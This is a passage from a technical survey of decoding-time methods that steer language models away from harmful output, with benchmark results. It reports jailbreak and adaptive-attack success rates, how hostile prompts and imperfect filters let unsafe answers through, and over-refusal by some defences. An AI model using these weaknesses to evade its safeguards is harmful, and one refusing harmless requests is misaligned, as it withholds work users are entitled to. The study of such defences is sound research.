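By Bayes' rule, the ratio is the factor by which the token changes the odds that the text is non-toxic. DExperts therefore uses only the evidence from the new token, while GeDi's prediction also includes the evidence from the prefix. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2, so a token four times as probable under the anti-expert as under the expert has its weight divided by 16. Before applying the ratio, the program discards tokens to which the main model assigns low probability, which stops the two small models from introducing odd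 words.

Three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments, using one graphics processor, was enough to reduce toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. The method also needs only the main model's token probabilities. Liu and colleagues applied it to a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

GeDi and DExperts learn from comments that people wrote, so their predictions reflect how such comments tend to continue, whereas the success probability depends on how the main model would continue the text. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) comes closer to estimating this probability by labelling every prefix of a training text with the outcome of the finished text, so a text of thirty tokens gives thirty training examples with the same label. If the training texts come from the main model, a classifier trained on these examples estimates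 the success probability directly.

Yang and Klein tested this on rhyming couplets, using ten million samples from GPT-2 Medium as training data. Given the first line of a closing couplet by Shakespeare, the model had to write a second line in the same metre that rhymed and ended a sentence. GPT-2 alone never managed it, nor did PPLM. A fine-tuned model succeeded 21% of the time and FUDGE 44%. In one case, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables the model wrote "pretty", which left "clear" for the end. (Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, because the checker's rules for metre and rhyme are narrow.)

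Yang and Klein keep the strength at 1, because any other value departs from Bayes' rule. They also state that FUDGE cannot guarantee that the text will have the desired attribute, since the classifier is approximate and the program considers only the 200 most probable tokens.

### Value functions and resampling

Unlike whether a line rhymes, the harmfulness of an answer is a matter of degree. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore replace the success probability with a value function. The value $V(x)$ of a prefix $x$ is the average reward the finished text would earn if the model continued without interference. The reward can be any score, such as one from a model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

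They look for the next-token distribution that best balances higher value against distance from the original model, which they measure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They prove that the best distribution is

$$P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x)\;e^{\lambda V(xy)},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on reward.

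If the reward is 1 for an acceptable text and 0 for any other, $V$ is the probability of success. Exact conditioning gives zero weight to a token that is certain to lead to failure. With $\lambda = 3$, this formula instead leaves that token's weight unchanged and multiplies the weight of a token that is certain to lead to success by about 20. The method therefore makes violations less likely but does not rule them out, even with a perfect value function.

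Mudgal and colleagues describe two ways to learn $V$. The first trains on the final reward of each text, as FUDGE does. They prove that, under certain technical conditions and with texts from the main model, this training settles where small changes would no longer bring the estimates closer to the true values. The second, CD-Q, uses the fact that a prefix's value is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. It can learn from texts that the main model did not write. InferenceGuard, a later method, also learns a value function, but adds a running safety budget to its input.

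The value function can also choose between longer pieces of text. The program samples several blocks from the unmodified model, each a few tokens long, and keeps the one that gives the highest value when added to the text so far. In Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, this reached the same reward as choosing the best of many complete answers, with up to ten times fewer samples. The reader waits for one block at a time instead of a full answer. But the program can only choose among the blocks it samples. If each block has a one in ten chance of turning away from a harmful answer, there is a 34% chance that at least one of four blocks does so.

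*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applies the resampling method from the previous section to semantic constraints. Learned functions called twists estimate how promising each parallel draft is, and at every step the program multiplies a draft's weight by the new estimate divided by the previous one. Suppose four drafts had equal weights and equal estimates, and their estimates are now 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the program draws four new drafts in proportion to the updated weights, it will copy the old ones 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 times on average.

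Over a whole text, each estimate appears in the numerator of one ratio and the denominator of the next, so the intermediate estimates cancel. If the last step uses the real checker, the result approaches the ideal target as the number of drafts grows. This holds even if the twists are inaccurate, provided they never give zero to a draft that could succeed. Reweighting one token at a time lacks this guarantee. With only a few drafts, however, an inaccurate twist can still eliminate the only promising draft early. The paper also derives bounds for estimating how far the samples are from the target. One of these needs an exact sample from the target, which is hard to get when success is rare.

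A program that can delete tokens can also recover from a poor choice within a single draft. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) tests one such method, VGB, on a task in which Qwen-2.5-0.5B must write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". The researchers estimate the probability of success without a trained predictor, by assuming that each remaining token has the same chance of obeying the rule. If that chance is 0.95, a valid prefix with 20 tokens to go has an estimated success probability of 0.36. Over a wide range of assumed chances, VGB's sentences were more coherent than those produced by local masking. The rule concerns only spelling, so this is only indirect evidence about harmlessness.

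Einbinder and colleagues use values to filter tokens, and report that this gives better trade-offs between safety, helpfulness and similarity to the original model than earlier methods did. The threshold described earlier limits only unnecessary changes, not how many harmful answers get through.

### A combination built for safety

The early methods aimed to control sentiment, topic or rude language in models that only continued a text. *SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) combined a change to the hidden state with an anti-expert, in chat models that already refuse many harmful requests.

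To change the hidden state, they wrote about 100 prompts, each containing ten harmful questions with safe answers. They ran the model on these prompts, recorded the average output of certain attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions, and summed these averages into a single vector. During generation, the program adds half of this vector to the hidden state at the ninth layer.

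The anti-expert is a model from the same family as the main model, fine-tuned on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. At each step, the program takes the higher of the two models' log-probabilities for each token and turns the results into a new distribution. It then subtracts 0.99 times this distribution from the main model's output.

The table gives the attack success rates for two models with 7 billion parameters. The prompts are direct harmful questions, except in one row, where they ask for the answer as instructions.

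| Question set | Llama-2 | Llama-2 with SafeInfer | Mistral | Mistral with SafeInfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 20.0% | 2.7% | 65.0% | 21.5% |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 3.6% | 59.1% | 34.6% |
| TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 6.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% |
| TechHazardQA, as instructions | 86.9% | 16.6% | 57.6% | 46.3% |
| HarmEval | 21.6% | 1.1% | 35.1% | 29.1% |

The results for Mistral are much weaker, so a rate measured on one model is a poor predictor of the rate on another. The HarmEval rates warrant extra caution because Banerjee and colleagues also took their demonstrations and the anti-expert's training questions from that set.

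The anti-expert accounted for most of the reduction. On AdvBench with Llama-2, the anti-expert alone reduced the rate to 1.9%, slightly better than the full method, while the vector alone reduced it only to 14.6%. On TechHazardQA, the vector alone raised the rate slightly, from 43.0% to 45.6%.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried five existing jailbreak methods on Llama-2. Attack success on AdvBench fell from 29–52% to 0–7%. None of the attacks was designed specifically to defeat SafeInfer.

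SafeInfer increased over-refusal only slightly. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the rate for Llama-2 rose from 17.8% to 20.1%. SafeDecoding, a method that raises the probability of tokens typical of safety warnings, also achieved low attack success rates, but its over-refusal rate was 80.3%.

### Measured reductions in toxicity

Researchers compared the early methods mainly on *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). This benchmark contains about 100,000 sentence openings from English web pages, taken in equal numbers from four ranges of toxicity. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening, and Perspective, the automated rater described earlier, scores each continuation from 0 to 1.

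The benchmark has two main measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Both depend on the most toxic of the 25 continuations, so they can be high even when most continuations are harmless. For GPT-2, the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.48. If every prompt carried the same risk, that would mean about 2.6% of individual continuations were toxic.

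Liu and colleagues compared several methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with GPT-2 Large as the main model. They ran PPLM, the slowest method, on only 1,000 of the prompts. Lower numbers are better in every column, and perplexity is a rough measure of fluency.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
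| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |

PPLM barely helped here, although Gehman and colleagues had found that it reduced the toxicity probability for a smaller GPT-2 from 0.48 to 0.17. That larger drop may be partly because they sampled only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM, rather than 25, to save time. If every prompt carried the same risk, this change alone would lower the unsteered model's figure from 0.48 to 0.23.

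These are older results for small models that continue web text, so they do not show how often a current chat model produces harmful answers. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts for which every model they tested, including the steered ones, wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more. Some of these prompts looked innocuous and ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

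Checking finished text worked better than PPLM in one comparison. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had a 1.4-billion-parameter model write up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly non-toxic. If none qualified, they used the one it rated least toxic. On non-toxic prompts, this lowered the toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.05, while PPLM lowered it to 0.25. Rewriting a 20-token continuation takes little computation, but the same approach would take much more for a long answer.

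### What the toxicity score misses

All the toxicity figures so far depend on Perspective. Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate 300 continuations for each method, and found that their toxicity ratings fell roughly in line with the automatic scores.

Perspective's toxicity score became less reliable as detoxification methods grew stronger. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and after strong detoxification most of these high scores were false alarms. Many of the false alarms contained words for social groups. In one heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". For such a model, a lower score may only mean that it mentions gay people less often.

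Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of continuations. The raters found DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, a much smaller difference than the drop in the automatically scored toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128 might suggest. The two results are compatible because most single continuations from either system are harmless, so raters would see little difference in toxicity within most pairs.

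In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied PPLM, GeDi and other detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium and measured its perplexity on non-toxic tweets. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-Aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities. The unsteered model's perplexity was already about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. This ratio grew to almost 400 as they increased GeDi's strength.

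Crowdworkers saw the same pattern in generated text. Every method tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English. With these prompts, crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often as they did with prompts in White-Aligned English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse. Many genuinely abusive comments also target minorities, so words for these groups appear in toxic text more often than in other text. A predictor trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect and these words as signs of toxicity. Steering then makes the model less likely to use either.

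In experiments that filtered the training data, Welbl and colleagues confirmed that detoxification harms some groups' language more than others'. They also proved that perplexity can fail to reveal this kind of harm. If a filter lets any given text through with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) on a text of $n$ tokens can rise by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, that is 0.046 per token, so a filter could block 99% of all texts about actresses and barely change the loss.

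Later work has addressed these objections only in part. Banerjee and colleagues checked the automatic judge by having people rate 40% of SafeInfer's answers, and GPT-4's verdicts matched theirs in more than 93% of cases. Tests such as XSTest now measure how often models refuse harmless requests, and Einbinder and colleagues limit unnecessary changes directly. But an over-refusal test can't detect the problem in a dialect unless some of its questions are written in that dialect. A limit on the average rate of unnecessary changes can also permit harm concentrated in one group. If 2% of prompts use a certain dialect, a method could spoil every answer to them and still keep its overall rate below 5%. Researchers also still use the automatic score, for instance in the 2026 experiments with hidden Markov models described in the previous section.

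Steering trained on one model's text may also work less well on another. *UniDetox* (2025) proposes training on specially generated text instead. It found that the effect of DExperts varied more than the effect of its own method across three models with about 7 billion parameters.

### Unfamiliar prefixes

Predictors can work outside their training data. FUDGE's training texts contained almost no correct couplets, yet its classifiers helped GPT-2 complete lines by Shakespeare. But this is an experimental result, and the training doesn't guarantee it for other kinds of prompts.

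Mudgal and colleagues train the value function to minimise its average squared error over a set of prompts and the main model's responses. This average can be small even if the value function is very wrong about rare prefixes. Suppose a predictor's estimates of the success probability are off by 0.01 on average, and one kind of prefix makes up a thousandth of the training data. The predictor could give all of these prefixes a success probability of 1 when the true value is 0, which would add only 0.001 to the average error. In general, an average error of $e$ allows an average error of up to $e/p$ on a group that makes up a share $p$ of the data. Since the error cannot exceed 1 anyway, this sets no limit when $p$ is $e$ or less. Errors on a kind of prefix that never appears in training do not count towards the average at all.

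Steering can also lead to unfamiliar prefixes. A program that favours tokens with high predictions will also favour tokens whose predictions are too high, as in the fooling examples that Dathathri and colleagues describe. Mudgal and colleagues compare models only at KL divergences below 10, because beyond that the steered models show clear signs of exploiting errors in the reward.

Someone who writes a hostile prompt can choose a prefix as rare as they like. Suppose an unusual prompt comes before "My landlord is", and the predictor gives "such", "a" and "from" the same success probability of 0.9. All three products shrink by the same factor, which rescaling cancels. The model then chooses "such" 60% of the time, as it would without steering, and raising the strength makes no difference.

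## Keeping a running safety budget

A program can also give each answer a fixed harm budget and subtract the harm added at each step. A mild insult might use a little of the budget, and a dangerous instruction nearly all of it. The program then looks for a helpful answer that ends before the budget runs out.

### Generation as a constrained decision process

The framework comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how to make good choices in sequence. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a cost for each action. For a language model, the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the rule appends the token to the prefix. A policy is any procedure for choosing the next token, so the unmodified model and a steered model are two different policies.

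A constrained Markov decision process has two costs. The policy should minimise the task cost, which measures how unhelpful the answer is, but only has to keep the safety cost, which measures harm, within a limit. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) supports this division, arguing that safe language has to obey constraints, such as not inciting harm, as well as maximise a reward.

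If step $t$ has a safety cost of $c_t$, the total cost of an answer is $\sum_t \gamma^t c_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 or slightly less, and when it is below 1, later costs count for less. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a cost at the 128th token counts for 88% of its full amount.

A limit $d$ on this total can apply to the average over all answers or to each answer, and the difference matters most for hostile prompts. Suppose the total is 1 for each answer to 99% of prompts and 100 for each answer to the hostile 1%. The average is 1.99, which meets an average limit of 10, even though the total for every answer to a hostile prompt is ten times that limit.

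### Why a fixed penalty weight falls short

The usual way to enforce a limit on average harm is to penalise harmful answers. The program multiplies an answer's harm score $c$ by a fixed weight $\lambda$, subtracts the result from the answer's reward $r$, and favours answers with a high value of $r-\lambda c$. Engineers often choose the weight by trial and error, but Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate it from a small set of sample prompts.

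Their method, LARA, starts from a policy of the same form as in Controlled Decoding, described in the previous section, but with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward:

$$P_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta},$$

where $y$ is a complete answer and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy should stay close to the model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that raising $\lambda$ never raises the average cost under this policy. A program can therefore sample several answers per prompt, reweight them with the formula, and use binary search to find the weight at which the average cost equals the limit.

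Suppose the model gives two answers with equal probability. One has reward 1 and cost 2, the other has reward 0 and cost 0, and $\beta$ is 1. To reduce the average cost to 0.5, the program needs a weight of about 1.05, which lowers the first answer's share from a half to a quarter. The average then meets the limit, but one answer in four still has cost 2.

This result applies to methods that choose among complete answers. For methods that steer one token at a time, Chittepu and colleagues call the calibrated weight a heuristic, because the exact next-token probabilities are intractable to compute. They also warn that the weight may be wrong if the prompts in use differ from the sample prompts.

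If every answer must stay within the limit, there may be no suitable weight. The table shows two answers to each of two prompts, with a limit of 10.

| | Reward | Safety cost | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer A | 30 | 12 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 20 | 4 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Prompt 2, answer C | 9 | 8 | 5 | 1 | −7 |
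| Prompt 2, answer D | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |

B is the right choice over A because A exceeds the limit, and C is the right choice over D because both are permitted and C is more helpful. But B scores higher than A only if the weight is above 1.25, and C scores higher than D only if it is below about 0.71, so no single weight gives both right choices. A lower weight lets a high reward outweigh a violation, while a higher one penalises answers that were already acceptable.

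### The budget tracker

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, replace the fixed weight with a record of how much of the allowance remains. They first described their method, InferenceGuard, in a 2025 preprint. The record is a number $z$ that starts at $d$ and changes at each step:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d.$$

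With $d=10$, $\gamma=1$ and four steps that cost 3, 4, 2 and 5, the budget runs out at the last step:

| Step | Cost | Remaining budget |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | −4 |

Dividing by $\gamma$ keeps the tracker consistent with the discounted total. Applying the rule repeatedly gives $\gamma^t z_t = d-\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k$, so $z_t$ is negative exactly when the discounted costs so far exceed the limit $d$.

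With the tracker, the constraint can be written into the task cost. The cost is unchanged while $z$ is above zero and is replaced by a penalty $n$ once $z$ is zero or below. As $n$ goes to infinity, so does the expected cost of any policy that sometimes exceeds the budget. The problem then becomes an ordinary decision process with a single cost to minimise and no separate constraint.

A large finite penalty can nearly eliminate overspending of the safety budget. Suppose some policy never overspends and has an average task cost of 5, and overspending adds a penalty of 1,000, charged once at the end of the answer. The best policy then has an average total cost, including penalties, of at most 5, so it overspends in at most 0.5% of answers. This bound requires non-negative task costs, because negative costs on other answers could offset the penalty.

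The tracker gives no advance warning, however. In the example, one unit is left after the third step, and the record doesn't show that the next step will use five. Ji and colleagues tried adding the tracker to methods that choose one token at a time and found it ineffective. The tracker has no influence until the budget is gone, and by then these methods cannot undo their earlier choices.

### Looking ahead with a critic

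InferenceGuard therefore trains a critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that predicts how an unfinished answer will turn out. Its input is the remaining budget together with the hidden states and other values that the language model has stored for the prefix. One output, or "head", estimates the success probability, which here is the probability that the answer will finish with some budget left. The other head predicts the final task cost.

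To train the critic, the researchers sampled five answers from the unmodified model for each training prompt and labelled the intermediate states with the outcomes. The critic therefore predicts how the unmodified model would continue without any later search.

Generation proceeds in blocks of 32 tokens, up to 128 tokens in total, with a search that builds on the block sampling in Controlled Decoding. In the main setting, the program performs these steps for each block:

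1. It samples 128 continuations from the unmodified model.
2. It gives the penalty score to every continuation for which the critic puts the chance of staying within budget at 50% or less. It scores the others by their predicted task cost.
3. If at least one continuation passes, it keeps the best 32 and moves on to the next block.
4. If none passes, it samples again, and this time blocks the tokens that the failed continuations had at the same positions.

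At the end, the program checks the actual remaining budget instead of the forecast. If the cost model can score unfinished text, the program can skip the critic and use the tracker directly at each block.

The search allows only two rounds of sampling per block. If both fail, the program keeps the best failed continuation and carries on, so it can return an answer it has already found to be over budget.

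### What "almost surely safe" means

The main theorem of Ji and colleagues states that the optimal policy under the infinite penalty keeps every answer within budget almost surely, meaning with probability 1. The proof uses the fact that answers that overspend have infinite cost. If they had any positive probability, the average cost would also be infinite, so if the average is finite, their probability must be zero.

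The theorem has three main conditions. Task costs must be non-negative and bounded, with some technical assumptions about continuity. An optimal policy with a finite cost must exist, meaning it must be possible to answer the prompt within budget. And the cost function must measure harm accurately, because the theorem only concerns the total this function assigns.

The tracker also needs non-negative safety costs, because a negative cost adds to the remaining budget. But the cost model in the experiments gives some text negative scores. The average safety cost of InferenceGuard's answers was −1.01 on one model and −2.94 on the other. If a tracker uses these scores unchanged, harmless text later in an answer can refill a budget that harmful text has used up.

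### How often answers stayed within budget

The 2025 preprint reports tests of InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with many direct harmful requests, using a budget of 10. The tests used Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which has had it. Without any intervention, 29.47% of Alpaca's answers and 75.89% of Beaver's stayed within budget. With the critic, the rates were 91.04% and 100%.

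The table compares methods on Alpaca. "Fixed weight" means the program scored answers with a penalty weight of 5, and "budget" means it used the tracker.

| Method | Average safety cost | Answers within budget | Average reward | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B alone | 1.33 | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Best of 500 answers, fixed weight | −1.27 | 52.17% | 6.04 | 145 |
| Best of 500 answers, budget | 0.42 | 65.74% | 7.78 | 145 |
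| Block search, fixed weight | −1.02 | 50.19% | 6.58 | 32 |
| Block search, budget | 0.64 | 58.89% | 8.29 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard without critic | −0.63 | 88.14% | 7.08 | 65 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | −1.01 | 91.04% | 6.81 | 71 |

In both direct comparisons, the fixed weight produced a lower average cost than the running budget did, but more of its answers exceeded the limit. It also produced lower rewards, perhaps because it keeps penalising answers that are already within budget. The same pattern appeared on Beaver, where block search with a fixed weight reached an average cost of −4.21 but still exceeded the limit on about one answer in eight.

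Most of InferenceGuard's advantage over plain block search seems to come from the second round of sampling. Ji and colleagues say plain search does worse because it is "blind to its previous mistakes". Adding the critic raised the rate on Alpaca by only about three percentage points.

Blocking tokens may make the text less fluent, because it pushes the model towards words it would rarely produce. In one sample answer, Alpaca declines to discuss causing an economic panic because such talk "might have dangerous implications towards reality". The search also takes about 65 times as long as Alpaca alone and 33 times as long as Beaver alone.

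The 9% failure rate on Alpaca is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem describes an optimal policy that can choose any text, while the program chooses from a limited number of samples. If each sampled block has a 1% chance of being acceptable, all 128 will fail 28% of the time, and two such rounds will both fail about 8% of the time. If a hostile prompt lowers that chance to 0.1%, both rounds will fail 77% of the time, even with a perfect critic. The real critic also makes mistakes, discarding some blocks that could have ended well and keeping some that cannot.

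A simple way to close much of this gap would be to return a fixed refusal, already known to score within budget, whenever the finished answer is over budget. Every output would then be within budget according to the cost model, but some of the failures would become refusals, including refusals of harmless requests that the cost model had scored incorrectly.

The 100% result on Beaver also doesn't confirm the theorem, because a finite test cannot establish a probability of exactly 1. The dataset has 3,400 test prompts. If the researchers drew one answer for each and none exceeded the safety budget, the true failure rate could still be nearly 0.1%.

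### One cost model as guide and judge

The researchers used the same cost model to train the critic, guide the search and score the finished answers. The 91.04% is therefore the share of answers whose scores from this model were within budget, and a person or a different classifier might rate the answers differently. The cost model also comes from the same project as Beaver and the test prompts, which may have made the budget unusually easy to meet.

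The reported measures are reward, average cost, share within budget, and time, but not over-refusal. One example suggests why over-refusal matters. Asked how to use drugs without becoming addicted, Beaver on its own recommended the smallest possible amount, a controlled setting and a qualified counsellor. InferenceGuard answered that there was no risk-free way and advised against using drugs at all. Public health has a real dispute over these two approaches, and a cost model that assigns the second answer a lower cost favours one side of it.

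Because costs are added up, whether a text stays within budget also depends on its length. If the cost model wrongly assigned 0.02 to each token of harmless text, 500 tokens would use up a budget of 10, while a single sentence revealing someone's address would pass if the model gave it a cost of 8. When ARGS, a method that chooses one token at a time, followed the cost model alone on Beaver, 98.4% of its answers stayed within budget, but their average reward was 0.01, compared with 5.83 for the unmodified model. Ji and colleagues explain that most of its answers were very short, which kept the total cost down.

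### Budgets and hostile prompts

Ji and colleagues expected the method to extend to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, but they left analysing whether the guarantee would hold to future work. The tracker's mathematics is the same for every prompt, but a jailbreak could still defeat the method by leaving almost no acceptable blocks to sample, causing the critic to make errors, or getting the model to write harmful text that the cost model scores as harmless.

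*Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, by Tan, Dong and colleagues, presents SEAT, a framework that targets jailbreaks and also accumulates risk over the whole sequence. According to the paper, earlier defences often reject benign content when a conversation mixes it with harmful content, and SEAT is designed to avoid this over-refusal.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) examines what happens when a search relies on an imperfect judge of safety. It studies a simpler procedure that samples $N$ complete answers, discards those a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. Like InferenceGuard, this procedure looks for the most helpful answer among those that a learned model accepts. The paper uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where the chosen answer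 passes the filter but is unsafe.

Drawing more samples can make the procedure more likely to return an unsafe answer, even if the filter's average error is tiny. Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter and earn a higher reward than any safe answer. The procedure returns an unsafe answer whenever it draws at least one of these, and the chance of that rises from 1% with one sample to 99% with 500.

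To measure the effect, Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark judged whether the chosen answers were unsafe. With one sample, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 samples and a reward model from the Beaver project, the share rose to 13.4%.

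They then changed only the reward model, keeping the same answers and filter decisions. With a model called Skywork, the share of unsafe answers fell to 6.8% at 256 samples. With either reward model, 1.6% of the choices were unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter. For the other unsafe choices, a safe answer was available, but the reward model ranked an unsafe one higher. The safety of a search therefore depends on its measure of helpfulness as well as its filter.

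A program can limit this effect by choosing less greedily among the accepted answers. If a share $\kappa$ of them is unsafe, the probability of returning an unsafe one differs from $\kappa$ by at most

$$\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

Here $C$ measures how strongly the program favours some answers over others, and equals 1 if it picks at random. With $\kappa=0.09$ and $C=1.25$, the probability is at most 23%, however many answers the program samples. But the filter still makes mistakes, and choosing less greedily is not always safer. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest reward.

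The formal results for larger $N$ apply only to independent samples of whole answers, so they don't cover a block-by-block search such as InferenceGuard's. Wachi and colleagues suggest that a search that repeatedly steers towards high scores could amplify a filter's errors even more, but they did not measure this.

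## Holding the hidden state inside a learned safe set

A search such as InferenceGuard's works only if the model samples some acceptable text. Changing the model's hidden state avoids this limit because it changes which tokens are probable. PPLM changes the hidden state before every token. Some later methods define a region of safe hidden states and correct only the states that fall outside it.

### The same push at every token

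Activation addition, one of the simplest methods, adds a fixed vector to the hidden state at one layer. To find the vector, researchers run the model on safe and unsafe answers, average the hidden states of each group, and subtract the unsafe average from the safe one. If $r$ is this difference and $h$ is a hidden state, the new state is $h+\alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Directional ablation uses the same vector but removes the part of $h$ that lies along it:

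$$h' = h-\frac{r\cdot h}{r\cdot r}\,r.$$

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, safe states average (0.5, 0), and unsafe states average (−0.5, 0). The vector $r$ is then (1, 0).

| Original state | After addition, strength 1 | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4), safe | (1.6, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) |
| (−0.3, 0.4), slightly unsafe | (0.7, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) |
| (−1.5, 0.4), very unsafe | (−0.5, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) |

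Addition moves all three states the same distance, even though the safe state needed no correction, and still leaves the very unsafe state outside the safe set. Ablation makes all three states identical, so the later layers have no information about how they differed.

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on four chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using nine kinds of attack. Addition made almost no difference on Gemma-2-9B, where attack success fell from 19.5% to 19.0%, or on Ministral-8B, where it rose from 51.2% to 51.3%. Ablation reduced attack success on Gemma to 13.6%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, fell from 74.2% to 49.5%, and over-refusal rose from 28.0% to 43.2%. The paper tested addition at only one strength, so a better-chosen value might have done more. SafeInfer's vector, which is also the same for every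 token, had similarly mixed effects.

### A region with flat boundaries

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* presents SaP, short for Safety Polytope, which leaves a hidden state alone unless it falls outside a learned region. A polytope is a shape with flat faces, such as a cube. An encoder first turns the hidden state $h$ into a list of 16,384 numbers, $z=g(h)$, which training encourages to be mostly zeros. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), a follow-up, writes the safe region as

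$$\mathcal{S}=\{z:\ \varphi_k\cdot z\le \xi_k\ \text{ for } k=1,\dots,K\}.$$

Each inequality allows everything on one side of a flat boundary, called a facet, and a safe state must satisfy all $K$ inequalities. Training pushes safe examples to the inner side of every facet and unsafe examples beyond at least one. Some facets specialised in particular topics, although the researchers had not assigned any. One reacted strongly to descriptions of kidnapping and another to bullying.

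During generation, SaP searches for the state closest to the model's hidden state that satisfies all the inequalities, using 100 small adjustments that reduce a penalty. It then replaces the hidden state with the result, and the remaining layers compute the next token.

An ordinary neural network classified the hidden states of Llama-2-7B as safe or unsafe with 97.3% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for the polytope, but it was much less effective for steering. Steering with the network reduced the GCG attack's success rate only from 30% to 27.1%, while steering with the polytope reduced it to 0.4%. This may be because a classifier can be accurate on the states that occur in ordinary text and still have a gradient that leads to states no text produces.

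Steering with SaP also made Ministral-8B produce incoherent text under many of the attacks. A harm classifier would presumably label such text harmless, so incoherence may account for part of the drop in attack success on that model.

The table shows how often an adaptive attack succeeded before and after adding SaP, in the original experiments and in a re-run by Tran and colleagues.

| Model | Original experiments | Re-run |
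|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60% → 2% | 72% → 76% |
| Ministral-8B | 100% → 14% | 74% → 70% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 100% → 100% | 62% → 63% |

SaP gave no clear protection in the re-run. Tran and colleagues attribute differences from the published results to their stricter data split, which kept the harmful test requests out of the training set. The split may not explain the whole gap, because the original adaptive test already used prompts from a separate benchmark. Tran and colleagues were also presenting a competing method, and could have tuned SaP less well than its developers did. They did vary its steering strength on Gemma, and its success rate against fixed attacks stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%.

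### Barrier functions

Engineers have long used barrier functions to keep machines such as robots out of dangerous positions. A barrier function $b(h)$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary, and negative outside. As the state $h$ moves, a controller has to choose its inputs so that

$$\frac{db}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha\, b(h),\qquad \alpha>0.$$

Under this condition, $b$ can fall quickly well inside the safe set, where it is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it. Outside the set, where $b$ is negative, it must rise. Integrating the condition shows that after time $t$, $b$ is at least $e^{-\alpha t}$ times its starting value. A state that starts inside the safe set therefore never leaves it, a property called forward invariance. If some available input satisfies the condition wherever the state may be, $b$ is a control barrier function.

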